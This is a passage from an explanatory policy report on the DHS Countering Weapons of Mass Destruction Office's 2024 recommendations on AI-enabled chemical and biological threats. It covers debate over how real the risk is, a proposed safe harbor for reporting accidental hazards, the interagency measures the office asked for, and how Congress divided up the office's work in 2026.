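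Two articles from autumn 2026 suggest that the barrier is lower than it seemed in 2024. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for several layers of defence after scientists used AI to produce novel viruses. Callahan had said in May 2024 that such help was mostly limited to work on a computer, which is no longer true for specialists. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four others for the biosecurity group SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on amateurs' lack of laboratory experience for security, because they think misuse may require less skill than people assume. Neither article shows that an amateur has succeeded, but both give reasons not to rely on the difficulty of the physical step alone.

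The opposite criticism is that the debate is about the wrong danger. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) call current discussion of CBRN weapons "so fantastical as to be unserious". They write that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons fill the headlines while Russia is using chemical weapons in Ukraine. They see a repeat of the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when speculation by people from other fields drowned out the specialists. Meanwhile, the government has closed committees and cancelled conferences where technical experts used to advise policymakers.

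History gives them some support. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) reports that after 2001 terrorists experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality, though it also considers whether this could change. But that record predates capable AI, so it is limited evidence about what AI will make possible. Pannu answered in her Axios interview that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI can do, and that the worst cases are worth preventing even if nobody knows when they might happen.

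Arnold and Mauroni's argument is strongest against measures that are expensive and useful only in an extreme scenario, such as a large system of data controls. It is much weaker against appointing a responsible official or routinely reporting odd orders, because these steps would also help with ordinary accidents and with the older weapons that worry Arnold and Mauroni. The CWMD Office would not have disputed their complaint about lost expertise, since much of its own plan was to spread such expertise more widely.

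### Safe harbor

People are unlikely to report problems if doing so could ruin them. Suppose a chemist uses an AI tool to look for a new medicine, and tests show that one of the candidates is extremely poisonous. She has not knowingly broken any rule, but she may fear an investigation or the loss of her job. It would be easiest for her to destroy the sample and say nothing, but then another laboratory using the same tool may make the same discovery. A safe harbor would let her report the result without being punished, and the authorities could then warn the tool's developer.

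Callahan told Nover that the protection should cover people who had inadvertently created a new threat and people who had noticed one "in the pipeline". An employer can promise the chemist that she will keep her job, but Callahan thought immunity from civil or criminal action might need regulation, even though the office generally did not want to lead with new rules.

If the immunity were too broad, someone who made a poison on purpose could escape prosecution by reporting it once discovery seemed likely. But the chemist might still keep quiet if immunity depended on a prosecutor later agreeing that the mistake was honest. The reports would also need protection, because a precise account of an accidental hazard could help an attacker.

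## What did it ask of government, and what was done afterwards?

A safe harbor and much of the rest of the plan would need the government's help. The CWMD Office wanted federal agencies to share warnings about AI more widely, agree on what to keep secret, add AI to their existing biodefence plans, educate people about the risks and develop AI for defence. Press accounts rarely identify the agency responsible for each task.

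### Sharing warnings

Federal agencies already exchange threat reports with each other and with state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The office wanted them to cover AI and CBRN threats regularly in these reports and in meetings, according to MeriTalk. This would cost little because the channels already existed. Callahan told the Washington AI Network that local police would probably encounter a CBRN threat first, because they deal with the public every day. Her office supported radiation detection in 15 major cities and sent out mobile detection teams about 200 times a year, so it knew many of the people who would need the warnings.

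The warnings would have to contain something police could use, perhaps a description of a suspicious purchase. A general notice that chatbots are improving would not help a detective. The office did not extend this work to state AI laws. When Haddad asked about Colorado's, Callahan said legislation was up to the states.

The report also mentioned the DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory panel that included heads of AI companies, as one way to share information and set good practice. Such a panel could get executives to agree on a policy, but it would be a slow way to pass on an urgent warning. DHS also said that developers' differing approaches made it crucial for the United States and its foreign partners to communicate, according to Good Morning America.

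### Deciding what is secret

The office asked for "common guidance among federal agencies on classification parameters" for AI and CBRN, as quoted by FedScoop. Without it, one agency might classify a fact that another discusses openly, and officials could not be sure what they were allowed to say when warning a developer. The "mosaic" that worried Callahan makes this harder, because agencies would have to decide when facts that are not secret individually become secret in combination.

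Several of the office's other proposals depended on this one, because experts could not write test questions for language models or train a company's red team until they knew what they could disclose. Strict guidance, however, would shut out developers' staff who have no security clearance.

The office also wanted regulators to agree on how to manage AI in chemical and biological research, according to Nextgov. FedScoop describes a wider effort to build agreement among people in national security, public health and animal health. These groups can easily disagree about the same research. For example, a public health scientist may want to publish a finding about a virus so that others can prepare for it, while a security official may want to withhold it in case someone misuses it.

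### Adding AI to existing plans

According to FedScoop, the office wanted AI-related CBRN risks added to the National Biodefense Strategy Implementation Plan and to three presidential directives, National Security Memorandums 15, 16 and 19. Memorandum 15 covers biological threats and pandemics, 16 covers the security of food and agriculture, and 19 covers the security of nuclear material and terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction.

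Amending these directives was a practical way to turn advice into duties. They already give agencies tasks, so an amendment could make a particular agency responsible for an AI risk without a new law. But a president can withdraw a directive as easily as amend it, so the duty might not survive a change of administration.

The office also proposed that a designated federal body run programmes to teach policymakers, scientists and the public what AI can do and what risks it brings. MeriTalk does not say which body this would be.

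### Using AI for defence

The report recommended developing the AI tools it described for tracing attacks and monitoring treaties. Axios reported that pattern recognition could detect signs of an attack beforehand, and that passenger screening already used AI. Callahan told the Washington AI Network that AI could help find new countermeasures and detect anomalies that people would miss. Her office was already using it in radiation detection, though she declined to give details.

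Early warning is probably the hardest of these uses because attacks are so rare. A system that screens a million harmless shipments and wrongly flags one in a thousand will raise about a thousand false alarms, and inspectors may never see a real one. Such a system is useful only if someone can check its alarms quickly and cheaply. When tracing an attack, investigators already know that something has happened, but a mistake could lead a government to blame the wrong country.

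### What DHS promised in 2024

When the report came out, a DHS spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would "explore how to operationalize the report's recommendations" through existing federal coordination groups and related work led by the White House. The spokesperson also said the office would build AI analysis into its threat and risk assessments and the planning and purchasing it did for other agencies, states and cities.

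Callahan told the Washington AI Network on 1 July 2024 that her staff were working on an implementation plan and on how to develop guidance for AI companies. She expected the guidance to reach them mainly through the AI Safety Institute, which had taken part in the discussions behind the report and had just hired people to work on CBRN threats. Haddad objected that the institute was only "getting up and running", and Callahan herself said it was "still early days".

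The implementation plan does not seem to have been published. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than seven months after Callahan mentioned the plan, and she left the office that year. The revocation did not cancel the recommendations, which had never been binding. But DHS had intended to carry them out partly through White House efforts, and the new administration had no obligation to continue those efforts.

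At least some of the guidance was still missing in 2026, when Pannu made her complaint about biological data. By then the Commerce Department had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### The case for and against closing the office

The office's legal authority had been uncertain since 2023, when Congress failed to reauthorise it. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* attributed this to procedural manoeuvres by Senator Rand Paul. The article reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was about to close the office, and suggested that it was mainly a convenient target. It also reported that the office had about twice as many contractors as federal employees.

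In its May 2025 budget request, the administration proposed breaking up the office and dividing its work among other parts of DHS. According to the Office of Management and Budget, some of the money would go to the Secretary's office, including funds for the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, which watches for signs of disease outbreaks.

Callahan argued against closing the office in an opinion article for The Hill, *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. She asked readers to imagine drones spraying a chemical over a packed stadium, and wrote that her office had seen commercial farm drones that could spray hundreds of gallons in minutes. She warned that cities hosting the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics would have to scramble for equipment and expertise. The office cost less than 1% of the DHS budget, and she thought no state could prepare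 for such attacks alone.

Her main evidence was the contacts the office had built. Officials in Seattle told her that the city's health and safety leaders met regularly only through the committees overseeing BioWatch, a programme that monitors the air for biological attacks. She wrote that this group was the first to detect COVID-19 in the United States, although BioWatch was not designed to do so. In Indianapolis, the office had helped bring in trained teams from as far away as Massachusetts and Florida to protect the Indy 500 motor race.

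These examples are a good argument against ending the programmes but a weaker one against moving them, since the same people could keep meeting under another agency. AI was only a small part of her case. She wrote that her office had studied how AI "could eventually lower the barriers" to developing weapons, but she did not mention the recommendations.

Some members of Congress also wanted to keep the office. Representative Andy Ogles introduced a bill on 11 February 2026 to extend the office's authority until 28 February 2027, but congress.wiki (2026) records no progress after that day.

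### How Congress divided the work

The DHS funding law for fiscal 2026, Public Law 119-86, took effect on 30 April 2026. Section 513 allowed DHS to move the functions of the office and its assistant secretary elsewhere in the department, following a table in the law's explanatory statement. Since fiscal 2007, Congress had barred DHS from using its general power to reorganise itself without permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) explains that the administration asked for an exception that would let it dismantle the office completely, and that Congress agreed.

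Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) lists where the work and the money went:

| New home within DHS | Work received | Funding for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Training and exercises, radiation detection in cities, biological support, general support | $217 million |
| Office of the Secretary | CBRN risk and detection planning, National Biosurveillance Integration Center | $57 million |
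| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, forensics, development of detectors | $54 million |
| Customs and Border Protection | Large radiation scanners and their support, portable detectors | $42 million |
| Coast Guard, Secret Service and Transportation Security Administration | Portable detectors | $4 million |

These sums come to about $374 million, roughly 9% less than the office received the year before, so most of its programmes survived. No item on the list mentions AI. Any further work on the 2024 recommendations would fit best with CBRN risk planning in the Secretary's office, but neither the law nor the list assigns it there.

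The office had already shrunk from 223 federal employees in September 2024 to 200 a year later and 137 at the end of March 2026, a month before the law passed. Some of the agencies that took over its work had also shrunk, including the Science and Technology Directorate, which lost about a quarter of its staff over the same period.

Chemical Facility Security News approved of some of the moves. Customs officers already work at the ports with the large radiation scanners, and FEMA already runs much of the department's training. But a civil service coordinator was to replace the assistant secretary, and the site expected this change to considerably reduce the work's influence within DHS. The site called on Congress to rewrite the law that defines the office's duties, or at least to hold hearings on the reorganisation.

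The loss of rank matters more for the AI recommendations than for equipment such as radiation scanners, which work the same after moving to another budget. The office could not order other agencies to agree on classification rules or amend their plans, so it had to persuade them. A coordinator will probably find that harder than an assistant secretary would.

Callahan's concern about the host cities also had some basis. The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement, *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, criticised "apparent disregard" for the legal deadline for awarding FEMA's 2025 preparedness grants. It said the delay had left states and localities "in a state of indefinite limbo" before the World Cup and other major events. The delayed grants were FEMA's own, but FEMA was now to run the office's programmes for cities too. Congress also invited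 FEMA to recommend "efficiencies or reductions" in the programmes it had received.

### Similar measures, and another possible move

A few instructions in the explanatory statement resemble the 2024 recommendations. One gave the Science and Technology Directorate 90 days to produce a funding plan for a new generation of biosurveillance systems, in consultation with universities, industry, and state and local governments. This would serve the office's aim of detecting outbreaks sooner, though the instruction does not mention AI.

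Congress also asked for briefings within 90 days on the department's use of AI and on preparations for AI-related emergencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was to give the second briefing, which would cover risk assessments and technical help for state and local governments. It concerned essential services that use AI in their operations, whereas the office had proposed similar information sharing because it was worried about people using AI to make weapons. None of these instructions cites the 2024 report, so the similarity is not evidence that the report influenced them.

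The CWMD Office's former work may soon move again. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, dated 3 April 2026, the administration proposed a new office within CISA to do most of it, including strategy, risk and intelligence analysis, biosurveillance, research and grants. According to the Congressional Research Service, Customs and Border Protection would buy the large radiation scanners, and other parts of DHS would buy their own portable detectors.

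If Congress agrees, a single office will again be responsible for most of this work, which would make it easier to take up the AI recommendations. But the administration requested 4.5% less for CISA as a whole than Congress had provided for 2026, even though the agency would take on this extra work. CISA also lost about a third of its staff between September 2024 and March 2026.
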